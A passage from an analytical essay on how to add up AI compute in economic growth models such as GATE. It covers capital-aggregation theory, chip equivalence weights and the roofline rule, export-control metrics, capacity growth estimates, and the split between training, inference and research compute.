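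If firms can buy as much power as they want, the right weight depends on the price of power. Suppose a unit of work earns $1. With free electricity, a new chip earns three times as much as an old one. At 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, the new chip earns $2.25 after power costs and the old one earns 50 cents, so the new chip is worth 4.5 old ones. At 80 cents, it is worth nine. At 5 cents, it is worth about 3.08, so a fixed weight of three would cause little error.

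The fixed weight of three comes from counting operations and can be calculated without an interest rate, but a total that uses it must still meet Leontief's and Fisher's conditions, just as a money total must.

*GATE* also limits usable compute because of heat, but it applies the limit to the total number of operations, whatever mix of chips performs them. Epoch AI calculated the limit from 1% of the solar energy that Earth receives in a year and a theoretical maximum of 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Heat depends on energy use, so less efficient chips would produce the same amount of heat with fewer operations.

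### Few aggregates pass the test

Real economies are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly. Felipe and Fisher (2003), in *Aggregation in Production Functions*, surveyed the theory for economists who use such functions in applied work and described the problems as insurmountable. Writing down a production function with a single K does not show that the economy has a quantity that behaves like K. In an earlier review, Murray Brown recommended at least suspending judgment on studies that use such aggregates.

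The same difficulty affects labour and output. Fisher (1969), in *The Existence of Aggregate Production Functions*, found that machines specific to one firm create problems for adding up capital, labour and output alike. Fisher later wrote that an aggregate of output exists only if every firm in effect produces the same basket of goods, with firms differing only in scale. A bakery and a steelworks produce different goods, so world output in GATE also fails the exact test. The number of workers fails it too, because people have different skills.

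Hardly anything in macroeconomics meets Fisher's condition, so it would be unfair to reject compute for failing it. AI chips probably come closer than lorries and looms do, because they all do arithmetic. But a model of AI-driven growth also uses totals for labour and output, and each total has its own error. These measures should be judged by how large their errors are for the comparison the model is making.

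### When an approximate index is good enough

An index with small errors would be enough for most purposes. *Approximate Aggregation and the Leontief Conditions* (Fisher, 1969) shows that Leontief's conditions must be nearly true for an index to be nearly right, unless the production functions behave more and more irregularly as the approximation improves. The new chip nearly meets these conditions where electricity is cheap, because it stays worth close to three old chips, but it does not where power is scarce.

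This result concerns an index that has to work for many different combinations of inputs. If an economy uses only a few combinations, a bad index can still perform well. For example, the firm with 1,000 old chips, 500 of the more efficient new ones and 1,250 kilowatts of power does 2,000 units of work an hour. Its index is 2,500, so it does 0.8 units of work for each unit of the index. If the firm doubles its old chips, new chips and power together, its index rises to 5,000 and its work to 4,000, exactly as the index predicts. An index that counted a new chip as one old chip, or as ten, would predict this equally well, because everything has doubled.

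If the firm doubles its chips without getting more power, the index again rises to 5,000 and the old pattern predicts 4,000 units of work. But the firm now has more new chips than it can run, so it can do only 2,500 units, and the prediction is 60% too high. No amount of data from the years of balanced growth would have revealed this error.

Fisher found something similar in simulations published in 1971. Each simulated economy had firms with different production functions of the kind Swan used, and machines could not move between firms. The conditions for a capital aggregate did not hold, but Fisher fitted a single production function to each economy's totals and checked how well it predicted wages. It predicted them well as long as labour's share of output happened to stay roughly constant. Fisher concluded that the steady share was the reason the function fitted, so a good fit was weak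 evidence that a true aggregate existed. Economists had often taken a steady labour share as a sign that the aggregate function was correct.

Economists still disagree about how far approximation can justify aggregate production functions. In *Approximate Surrogate Production Functions*, Bertram Schefold accepted that the Cambridge debate had ruled out an exact aggregate in general, but asked whether approximate ones might exist for large systems. Petri (2025) found Schefold's defence of their usefulness unconvincing. Petri's paper, *The Cambridge Critique and Professor Schefold*, is the latest reply in a long exchange between the two.

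An approximate index of compute is easiest to defend when it adds up the chips in use at one time. With constant spending and *GATE*'s default rates of depreciation and initial hardware progress, chips from the latest three yearly purchases provide about 83% of physical compute. If the weights on all older chips were 20% too high, the total would be about 3% too high.

Comparisons over long periods are much more sensitive to the weights. After 15 years at GATE's depreciation rate, less than 1% of the original chips are left, so measured growth depends almost entirely on how many old chips each new one counts for. If hardware reached GATE's default ceiling, a dollar's worth of new chips would count the same as $100,000 worth of chips bought at the start. By then, the proportions of chips, power, data and human labour would almost certainly have changed, and past data could not show whether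 the old weights still worked.

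## Differences between generations of AI chips

Nvidia released its A100 chip in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. Its data sheets rate the A100 at 312 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) and the H100 at 989 trillion, so an H100 counts as 3.2 A100s in a capital stock measured in FLOP/s. But a chip reaches its rated speed only when data arrives fast enough to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, and in many AI jobs those circuits are idle most of the time. On those jobs, an H100 may do the work of only 1.6 A100s.

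### What a rated speed leaves out

These ratings are for numbers that take up 16 bits of memory each. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed at which a chip can process them. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and it has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. The newer B200, on sale since late 2024, can perform 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a guide to chip specifications by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its 16-bit speed is 2,250 trillion operations per second. It therefore equals 2.3 H100s on work that needs 16-bit numbers, but 4.5 if a developer can switch from 8-bit numbers on the H100 to 4-bit numbers on the B200 without making the model noticeably worse. Nvidia's data sheets can also mislead, because they often give most prominence to speeds twice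 as high as these, which assume that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero.

Memory size also matters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a B200 has 180. Suppose a company runs a model on a server with eight chips, and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) take up 500 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes, which leaves 140 free. Eight B200s have 1,440, which leaves 940. The B200 server has 2.25 times as much memory but 6.7 times as much free space.

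The model uses that space to store intermediate results for all the text in each conversation. Long conversations fill it up, and SemiAnalysis found that operators then have to move some of the results to slower memory. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran coding agents on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. When they added a shared store for intermediate results, output per chip-hour rose 3.7-fold, although the chips' rated speed was the same in both runs. Without the store, the server had spent 60% of its text-reading work on text it had already processed in the session. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it had an interest in the result.

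Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves on a real job. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gives 38% to 43% for training the largest one. Better software can greatly raise the output of the same hardware. Nvidia reported a 2.7-fold gain in six months on one of its systems, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), a blog post about SemiAnalysis's tests, describes a technique that lets a model propose several tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. At 150 tokens a second per user, it cut the cost of a million tokens from about $2.35 to $0.11. *GATE* would count such gains as software efficiency and apply them equally to every chip, but software tuned for new hardware may do little for old hardware.

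### The roofline rule

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic circuits. It is 2.04 trillion bytes per second for the 80-gigabyte A100 and 3.35 trillion for the H100.

Suppose a job requires O operations and has to move B bytes. If a chip's peak speed is P and its bandwidth is W, the arithmetic takes at least O/P seconds and moving the data takes at least B/W seconds. A chip can do both at once, so the job takes at least the longer of these two times. Dividing O by that time gives the highest speed the chip can attain:

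attainable speed = the lesser of P and W × (O/B)

O/B is the number of operations the job performs for each byte it moves. On a graph, attainable speed rises with O/B until it reaches the chip's peak and then stays flat, like the outline of a roof. Engineers call this the roofline rule, a name from a 2009 paper by Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson.

The A100 reaches its peak speed at 312/2.04, or about 153 operations per byte, and the H100 at about 295. Below 153, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and an H100 is 3.35/2.04, or 1.6, times as fast as an A100. Above 295, both run at peak speed, and the H100 is 3.2 times as fast. In between, the ratio rises gradually. At 200 operations per byte, for example, the A100 runs at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second and the H100 can reach 670 trillion, a ratio of 2.1.

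Language models do a lot of their work at the low end of this range. To generate each token, a chip reads every parameter the model uses and does one multiplication and one addition with it. For a 16-bit parameter, that is two operations for two bytes, or one operation per byte. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture-capital firm Wing VC, puts the usual figure at one or two operations per byte, compared with the 200 to 300 that the chips are built for.

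An operator can raise the number of operations per byte by serving many users together. If the chip reads a parameter once and uses it for 100 replies, it does 100 operations per byte, but each user waits longer. Nexithon Technologies reported November 2026 test results for a system built with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. With five requests at a time, it produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, the same kind of system produced 48,929 tokens a second, about 61 times as many, but each user received 32. Training doesn't face this trade-off, because developers can process very large batches of text at once.

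The table applies the roofline rule to five Nvidia chips, using 16-bit speeds. Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China under US export controls.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | H100s it is worth at 1 operation per byte | At 200 | At 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.04 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 1.19 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
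| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.28 |

An H20 is equivalent to more than one H100 when a model generates text for one user at a time, but to less than a sixth of one in a large training run, so no fixed weight could suit both uses. A B200 is equivalent to 2.3 to 2.4 H100s in every column, so by this rule the difference between the B200 and the H100 is very nearly capital-augmenting, as Fisher's theorem requires.

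This may not last, because arithmetic speed has generally grown much faster than bandwidth. Wing VC put the increase from the A100 to the Rubin generation at 56-fold or more for low-precision arithmetic and 11-fold for bandwidth. The rule also applies to one chip at a time and ignores memory size and the links between chips, which make a very large difference.

### How practical indices choose weights

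Epoch AI's data on chip sales measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, counting an A100 as 0.32, an H20 as 0.15, an H100 or H200 as 1, and a B200 or B300 as 2.53. These weights are ratios of rated 8-bit speed. The B200's weight is slightly higher than in the table above because it matches the speed Nvidia quotes for the chip in its large racks. Overall, the weights are close to those for 500 operations per byte, so they are better suited to training than to writing replies.

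The choice of 8-bit speed also affects the result. Google's TPU v4 is no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so it counts as 0.14 of an H100. If Epoch AI had used 16-bit speed, it would count as 0.28.

A total weighted by computing power is more informative than a count of chips. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful.

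US export controls account for precision by using total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores about 15,800 at either its 16-bit speed (989 × 16) or its 8-bit speed (1,979 × 8). The A100 scores 4,992, just above the main threshold of 4,800. The H100's score is again 3.2 times the A100's, since the measure does not include memory.

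Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit these rules. The first version, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower links. Epoch AI gives them the same weights as the originals. In October 2023 the US government dropped the link test, which brought both chips under control. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,370 on processing performance but has more memory bandwidth than an H100. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider exports to China case by case for chips below limits of 21,000 for processing performance and 6.5 trillion bytes per second for memory bandwidth.

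### What prices imply about the weights

Customers pay for what a chip can do, so relative rents give another estimate of what one chip is worth in terms of another. Until June 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, listed a machine with eight 80-gigabyte A100s at $40.97 an hour and one with eight H100s at $98.32. The ratio was 2.4, about midway between the roofline rule's 1.6 and 3.2. An A100 would also take 2.4 times as long as an H100 on a job that split the H100's time equally between arithmetic-limited and memory-limited work.

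That month, AWS cut the two prices by 33% and 44%, and the ratio fell to 2.0 even though the chips had not changed. If chips were weighted by their rents, the measured quantity of capital would therefore change with the market, which a physical unit was meant to avoid.

Prices can still reflect differences that rated speeds miss. Nexithon Technologies quotes 2026 AWS guidance that an H200 costs about 17% more than an H100 and does about 9% more work, but an index of rated speed treats the two as identical. Epoch AI's sales data include rough purchase prices of $12,000 for both the H20 and the A100, and $25,000 for the H100. The H20 has less than half the A100's rated speed but about twice its bandwidth, so buyers may have been paying for the bandwidth. The H20's price is weak evidence, though, because export controls prevented Chinese firms from buying the alternatives.

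### How fast capacity is growing

Growth in world computing capacity can be measured from the chips sold in a period (a flow) or from all the chips sold so far (a stock). Juniewicz and You (2026) measured the flow in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. They found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its Rubin chips by July 2026, so the apparent slowdown may be a lull between generations.

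Using sales up to late 2025, Epoch AI earlier estimated that total available capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. But it had fitted this trend to quarterly sales rather than to the stock of chips. The stock grows at the same rate as sales if sales grow at a constant rate for long enough. When sales growth slows, the stock's growth takes time to slow to the same rate. For example, if sales are 1 in 2022, 6 in 2023, and then grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock grows 3.1-fold in 2024, 2.7-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2026.

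Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have failed or firms have retired. If 30% of chips were lost each year, as in *GATE*, and sales grew 2.5-fold a year, the surviving stock would be about 17% smaller than Epoch AI's count but would grow at the same rate.

The stock grows much faster if chips are weighted by how well they run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps). Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the agent-running capacity of all chips sold had grown 4.6-fold, while their total 8-bit speed had grown 2.6-fold. Both figures are for the stock, so the 4.6 is comparable to the 2.6, not to the 2.5 for quarterly sales.

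Li got the higher figure by combining chip sales with Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index estimates how much each kind of chip could produce on the same agent workload, taking account of memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Nexithon Technologies reported that one GB300, a B300 chip in one of Nvidia's large racks, is worth roughly 25 H100s by this measure. The same chip is worth 2.5 H100s if only 8-bit speed is compared.

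A made-up stock with only these two kinds of chip shows how the same purchases can produce both growth rates.

| | At the start | A year later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 100 | 100 | none |
| GB300s | 25 | 129 | 5.2-fold |
| 8-bit speed, in H100s | 162.5 | 422.5 | 2.6-fold |
| Capacity to run agents, in H100s | 725 | 3,325 | 4.6-fold |

The gap between the two rates comes from the changing mix of chips, so it shrinks as the old chips become a smaller share. If 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold again the next year, entirely through more GB300s, capacity to run agents would grow only 3.0-fold. Epoch AI also expects the pace to slow.

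The factor of 25 comes from modeling one kind of work and would be different for another. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* mentions gains of up to 100-fold over an H100 for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. That is a best case, with the newer chips using lower-precision numbers. The calculation in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that all the world's chips are serving a single open model, Kimi K2.6. Any such index requires choosing a workload, and its weights will become outdated as models change. Adding up rated speeds avoids that choice, but it would have missed more than half of the year's growth in capacity to run agents.

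### Why scattered chips do not equal one cluster

A total in H100-equivalents adds up chips regardless of where they are. This is reasonable for work that splits into separate requests, as long as each group of chips is large enough to hold the model, because two identical data centres can handle twice as many requests as one.

The size of the groups still matters. Nvidia sells the B300 in servers that link eight chips and in racks that link 72. Epoch AI's index gives each chip in a rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a chip in a server, according to Nexithon Technologies. One rack of 72 can therefore do as much as about 137 of the same chips in groups of eight. No fixed weight for a B300 can account for this difference, because it comes from the links, which are capital that a count of chips leaves out. This violates Fisher's condition for a partial aggregate, which requires that what a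 chip adds not depend on the capital that the index omits.

Training a single model is harder to divide. In each step, the chips process different parts of a batch of text, then exchange corrections to the model's parameters before starting the next step. Adding chips gives each one less text to process but does not reduce the exchange in proportion. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 8,192 H100s, each chip performed about 430 trillion operations per second. With 16,384 H100s and the same amount of text in each batch, each chip performed 400 trillion, so doubling the number of chips increased the work done per second by a factor of 1.86. Developers can use larger batches to keep more chips busy, but beyond a certain size, a larger batch does little to reduce the number of steps needed.

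Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph modelled these limits in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024). They found that, for a three-month run, moving data would start to reduce utilisation significantly at about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that a run above about 10³¹ FLOP would be infeasible even at low utilisation. They thought that larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, might allow much larger runs if developers could make these changes work.

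A three-month run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 3 million H100s at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run at the time of the estimate, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, they would grow from Grok 4's size to 10²⁸ FLOP in just under two years.

*GATE* has no limit of this kind because it assumes that operations add up, however many chips share the work. Even with software efficiency at its default ceiling, automating every task takes 10³²·⁵ physical operations of training, about 30 times the size that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered infeasible. The comparison is rough, since GATE adds up training over many years and new hardware or methods could raise the limit.

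The world's chips are also spread over many sites. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At 16-bit precision that is about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, or 15 times the figure in Restrepo's model. Epoch AI has estimated that one of the largest data centres, at New Carlisle in Indiana, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, less than a twentieth of that total. But the largest sites have been growing faster than the world stock. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year.

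### One number or several

Some people who track AI hardware would prefer to record memory size, bandwidth and link speed separately rather than rely on operations alone. Anyone could then weight the measures for the job they cared about. Chip designers would also find it harder to do well on the index while falling behind on everything else, or to stay under a legal threshold while selling a chip that is excellent at running models. The H20 is the best argument for this view, because a regulator who looked only at its low rated speed would have had little reason to worry about it.

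A simple index also has advantages. Anyone can calculate it from a data sheet, even for chips that nobody outside the manufacturer has tested, and it does not have to change whenever developers adopt a new kind of model. A growth model with a single term for compute cannot use a list of specifications, and combining them into one number requires an assumption about what the chips will be doing.

Rated speed is a fairly good guide to training capacity within one well-connected site. If a model covers many orders of magnitude of compute growth, an error of two or three times in the A100's weight changes little. A tenfold error in the weight of the chips that now make up most new sales is more serious, particularly if the model uses total compute to calculate how many digital workers the world can run. Epoch AI's sales data list the number of chips of each type alongside their H100-equivalents,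 so researchers can apply different weights to the original counts.

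## Training, inference and research as different uses of compute

Identical chips can contribute very differently to an economy depending on whether their owners use them to train or run models. In *GATE*, training and inference share a single pool of effective compute, and better software raises the value of both by the same percentage. Recent measurements, however, suggest that software has been improving training and inference at different rates.

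### Why training and inference are different inputs

Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ operations to train a model, which then needs 10¹⁵ operations for a typical task. A billion tasks take 10²⁴ operations of inference and ten billion take 10²⁵, but training takes 10²⁶ either way. The trained model, like an invention, is what economists call non-rival, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Inference compute is rival, since operations used for one customer's task are not available for another's.

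Epoch AI derived a production function from this difference. Let T be the compute that trained a model and I the compute that runs it. Doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies of the model can work at once. Epoch AI also assumed that a developer can make up for a tenfold cut in T by raising I by a factor of 10^m, where m is a constant. Together these assumptions imply

output = constant × I × T^m

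Epoch AI's earlier work suggested that m is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If m is exactly 1, a developer with twice as many chips can double both T and I and get four times the output, because it runs twice as many copies and each copy is more efficient. These are increasing returns to scale, whereas Fisher's theorem about adding machines together assumed constant returns.

Under the formula, training and inference compute can be meaningfully added together if developers can move chips between the two uses and always choose the best split, because output then depends only on the total. Otherwise, the same total can produce very different outputs. Suppose m is 1 and a developer puts 10²⁶ operations into each use. Moving nine-tenths of the training compute into inference would leave the total unchanged but cut output by 81%.

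Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the split that reaches a given level of performance with the least total compute. Training's share is m/(1 + m), where m is the percentage by which inference compute can fall, at the same performance, when training compute rises by 1%. That share is half when m is 1 and two-thirds when m is 2. With m at 1, a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could get the same results with 10 units of each, reducing its total from 101 units to 20.

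Epoch AI does not expect the formula to hold at every scale. The trade-off works over a few orders of magnitude at most, and any product presumably needs some minimum amount of inference, however much compute goes into training.

### How far inference can replace training in GATE

A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason at greater length, or by generating many answers and picking the best. *GATE* represents this by converting extra inference into an equivalent amount of training:

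equivalent training compute = C_T × ι^(1/m)

C_T is the size of the largest training run, ι is the factor by which inference on a task exceeds the usual amount, and m is defined as before. Epoch AI puts m between about 1 and 2. In its example, the largest run used 10³⁰ FLOP, m is 2 and the model gets 100 times the usual inference. The model then counts as if it had used 10³⁰ × 100^(1/2), or 10³¹ FLOP, in training.

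The extra inference makes each task more expensive. If a task calls for more training compute than the largest run has used, *GATE* multiplies its inference requirement by

(training compute the task calls for / C_T)^m

The amount of work that an effective FLOP of inference does depends on how much training came before it. Suppose the largest run has used 10³³·⁵ effective FLOP, enough for AI to do 55% of tasks at the default settings. A task at the 70% mark requires ten times as much training compute. With m at 2, AI can already do that task, but only with 100 times the usual inference, so chips that could have supplied 1,000 digital workers supply 10. If training compute later grows tenfold, the same chips supply 1,000, with no change in hardware or software efficiency.

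Epoch AI based its range for m on Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson's 2023 survey of techniques. For each technique, they estimated the largest range, in orders of magnitude, over which training and inference compute could replace each other. Dividing the inference range by the training range gives m for that technique.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Implied m |
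|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Searching through possible moves, as in game-playing AI | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Removing unneeded parameters | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Sampling many answers that are expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| Sampling many answers that are cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |

Inference can substitute for training over the widest range when answers are easy to check, such as a computer program that passes or fails its tests. In that case, a million times as much inference could replace a thousandfold difference in training. Most techniques cover only one or two orders of magnitude, and combining them rarely extends the range beyond a few. GATE therefore sets a maximum value for ι, and tasks beyond that limit become possible only after a larger training run.

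### Evidence from reasoning models

The 2023 survey came before reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first one in late 2024. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, reports that on some science and mathematics benchmarks, an ordinary model of similar size would have needed about ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model.

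Ruiloba Portilla also compared how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude.

This is a ratio of tokens, but GATE's m is a ratio of operations. Models with less training compute are usually smaller, so each token takes fewer operations. Two models in the comparison, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, differ ninefold in training compute but only 1.4-fold in the parameters they use for each token. If that was typical, the less-trained models needed about 10 times as many operations, and m is about 1. If parameters instead grew with the square root of training compute, a common rule for getting the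 most out of a training budget, the factor is about 4.5 and m is about 0.7. Both values are at or below the bottom of GATE's range, which would make inference a better substitute for training than GATE assumes. But this is weak evidence for any exact value, because it comes from one benchmark and the comparison mixes models that used different algorithms.

The limits on substitution look firmer. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores for models from every period stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, although newer models could use more tokens before reaching that point. The benefit of extra tokens also varied by task. The larger gpt-oss model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on another benchmark, tau2-bench. Extra inference seems to help a weak model most on problems it can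 already nearly solve.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) supports this with a theoretical analysis of a simplified system that generates several answers and uses a scoring model to choose between them. Extra inference was a better use of compute than extra training when the scoring model was good and the task was easy, but its advantage shrank as the task got harder. If real systems behave this way, m is larger for harder tasks, whereas GATE uses one value for all tasks.

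Training operations also differ in how much inference it takes to match them. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its successes. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites evidence that a tenfold increase in inference often improves performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training. For reinforcement learning, Ord later estimated from OpenAI's published charts that a 100-fold increase in inference was worth a 10,000-fold increase in training. On those figures, a tenfold increase in inference is worth a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

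Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that Ord's second estimate is based on thin data, because the charts had few points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. In another study, a better reinforcement-learning method improved performance more than twice as much per order of magnitude of compute as an older one. The figure of 10,000 may therefore reflect an early, inefficient method rather than a lasting property of reinforcement learning.

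### How much compute goes into research

Developers also use compute to test ideas, generate training data and train models that they never release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. About 10% of the $5 billion went into the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had published accounts before listing on the stock market.

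These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations probably differ. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix a failed one, whereas developers try to keep them busy throughout a final run. If final runs got twice as many operations per dollar as the rest of OpenAI's compute spending, their 10% share of spending would be about 18% of the operations. The dollar figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI's total relies on press reports of investor documents, and its estimate of the number of chips used to train GPT-4.5 ranges from 40,000 to 100,000.

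Experimental results are non-rival, like a trained model. A method that works can improve every later model, including those of competitors who learn about it. But experiments do not make any single training run larger. If someone entered all of OpenAI's R&D compute in *GATE* as training, the largest run would look about ten times as large as it was, and AI would appear able to do another 15% of tasks. GATE avoids this by dividing compute only between training and inference and measuring software research in dollars. As a result, a shortage of experimental compute cannot slow research in GATE.

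Inference can be part of training. During reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of answers to practice problems. An engineer would call this inference, but its purpose is to create a better model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) therefore separates inference for outside users from inference inside a company's training programme. AI companies also run models to do research work such as writing code. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on how much companies spend on this and found none.

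### Measuring the output of each use

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff working paper, estimates how much AI output the United States produced from 2023 to 2025, with separate quality adjustments for inference and R&D. Its training category covers all model development, including experiments and generating training data.

Korinek and McKelvey started with projections of the electricity used by US data centres. They used data on the mix of chips and the power each type draws to calculate how many hours each type ran. Multiplying those hours by the chips' speeds gave total physical compute, and multiplying them by hourly rental prices gave total spending. They held the rental price of each type of chip constant over time. As a check, they made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales. It showed faster growth in spending, 3.9-fold in 2024 and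 2.7-fold in 2025, compared with about 2.4-fold a year in the United States. They considered the two estimates consistent after allowing for the difference in geography.

Hardly any data exist on how companies divide their compute, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed that half of it went to inference and half to R&D. They then adjusted each half for quality.

The price index for inference uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies. It combines monthly changes in the price of the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token fell 35-fold a year, but models' answers to benchmark questions also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the cost of an answer of given quality fell only about 16-fold a year.

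According to a 2024 estimate, the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year, so a unit of physical compute does roughly three times as much training as it did a year earlier.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute ($ billion) | 36.9 | 90.5 | 219.2 |
| Physical compute (million H100-equivalents) | 1.09 | 3.41 | 10.7 |
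| Growth in quality-adjusted inference | | 39.0-fold | 38.5-fold |
| Growth in quality-adjusted training | | 8.8-fold | 8.9-fold |
| Growth in both combined | | 23.9-fold | 23.7-fold |

Over two years, physical compute rose about tenfold in each use. Quality-adjusted training rose about 78-fold and quality-adjusted inference about 1,500-fold.

The assumed equal split between R&D and inference affects the combined figure, but other realistic splits also give rapid growth. Epoch AI estimates that R&D took about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. It also reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, an R&D share of 60%. With those shares, combined output would have grown about 17-fold or 21-fold in 2024, respectively, instead of 24-fold. A change in the split over time could matter more, because a rising share for inference would add to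 inference growth each year.

The combined figure also depends on the averaging method. Korinek and McKelvey's 23.9 is the simple average of 39.0 and 8.8, which weights each use by its share of spending and in effect values output at start-of-year prices. Inference becomes much cheaper relative to training during the year, so its growth counts for less at end-of-year prices, and total output grows 14.4-fold. The Fisher index, a standard compromise that takes the geometric mean of the two results, gives 18.5-fold. The choice would hardly matter in an ordinary industry, where relative prices move by a few per cent a year.

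The price index for inference is the most uncertain part of the calculation. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Ruiloba Portilla got a median of 73-fold from the cost of running one set of benchmarks. With those rates, Korinek and McKelvey's method would give growth in quality-adjusted inference of about 12-fold to almost 180-fold a year. Actual rental prices may also have fallen, in which case spending and the inference output calculated from it grew more slowly than Korinek and McKelvey estimated.

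### Benchmark gains and economic value

Korinek and McKelvey warn that higher benchmark scores may not bring a proportional gain in economic value. People may use a powerful model for tasks that a much simpler one could do, or for work that is worth little to them. Models can also do well on standardised tests before they are useful across much of the economy.

The paper's measure of "AI GDP" treats the AI sector as a separate economy that imports electricity and labour and sells services to everyone else. At each year's prices, the sector's output rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025. At 2023 prices, the 2025 output is $31 trillion, more than the whole of US GDP in 2023. Customers bought that much AI only because its price had collapsed, and many of the extra uses were presumably worth little more than the new price.

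Korinek and McKelvey calculated, as an upper bound, that US economic growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if the quality gains had passed fully into final output. They do not think this happened. Better computer chips and free internet services had a limited effect on GDP because people still had to do the work that went with them. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to have a larger effect if it can also replace people in that work.

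A growth model that converts inference compute into digital workers has the same problem. The 39-fold growth is in the number of benchmark answers of a fixed quality. It would mean 39 times as much labour only if useful work grew in proportion to benchmark answers, which nobody has shown.

### One software index for two uses

The 16-fold and threefold adjustments are not directly comparable. The 16-fold figure is the fall in the price of inference, so it includes cheaper computing as well as better software. The threefold figure is the gain from each unit of physical compute. For a fair comparison, one can divide the growth of inference output in 2024 (39-fold) by the growth of physical compute (3.1-fold). By this measure, output per unit of physical compute rose 12.5-fold in inference, compared with 2.8-fold in training.

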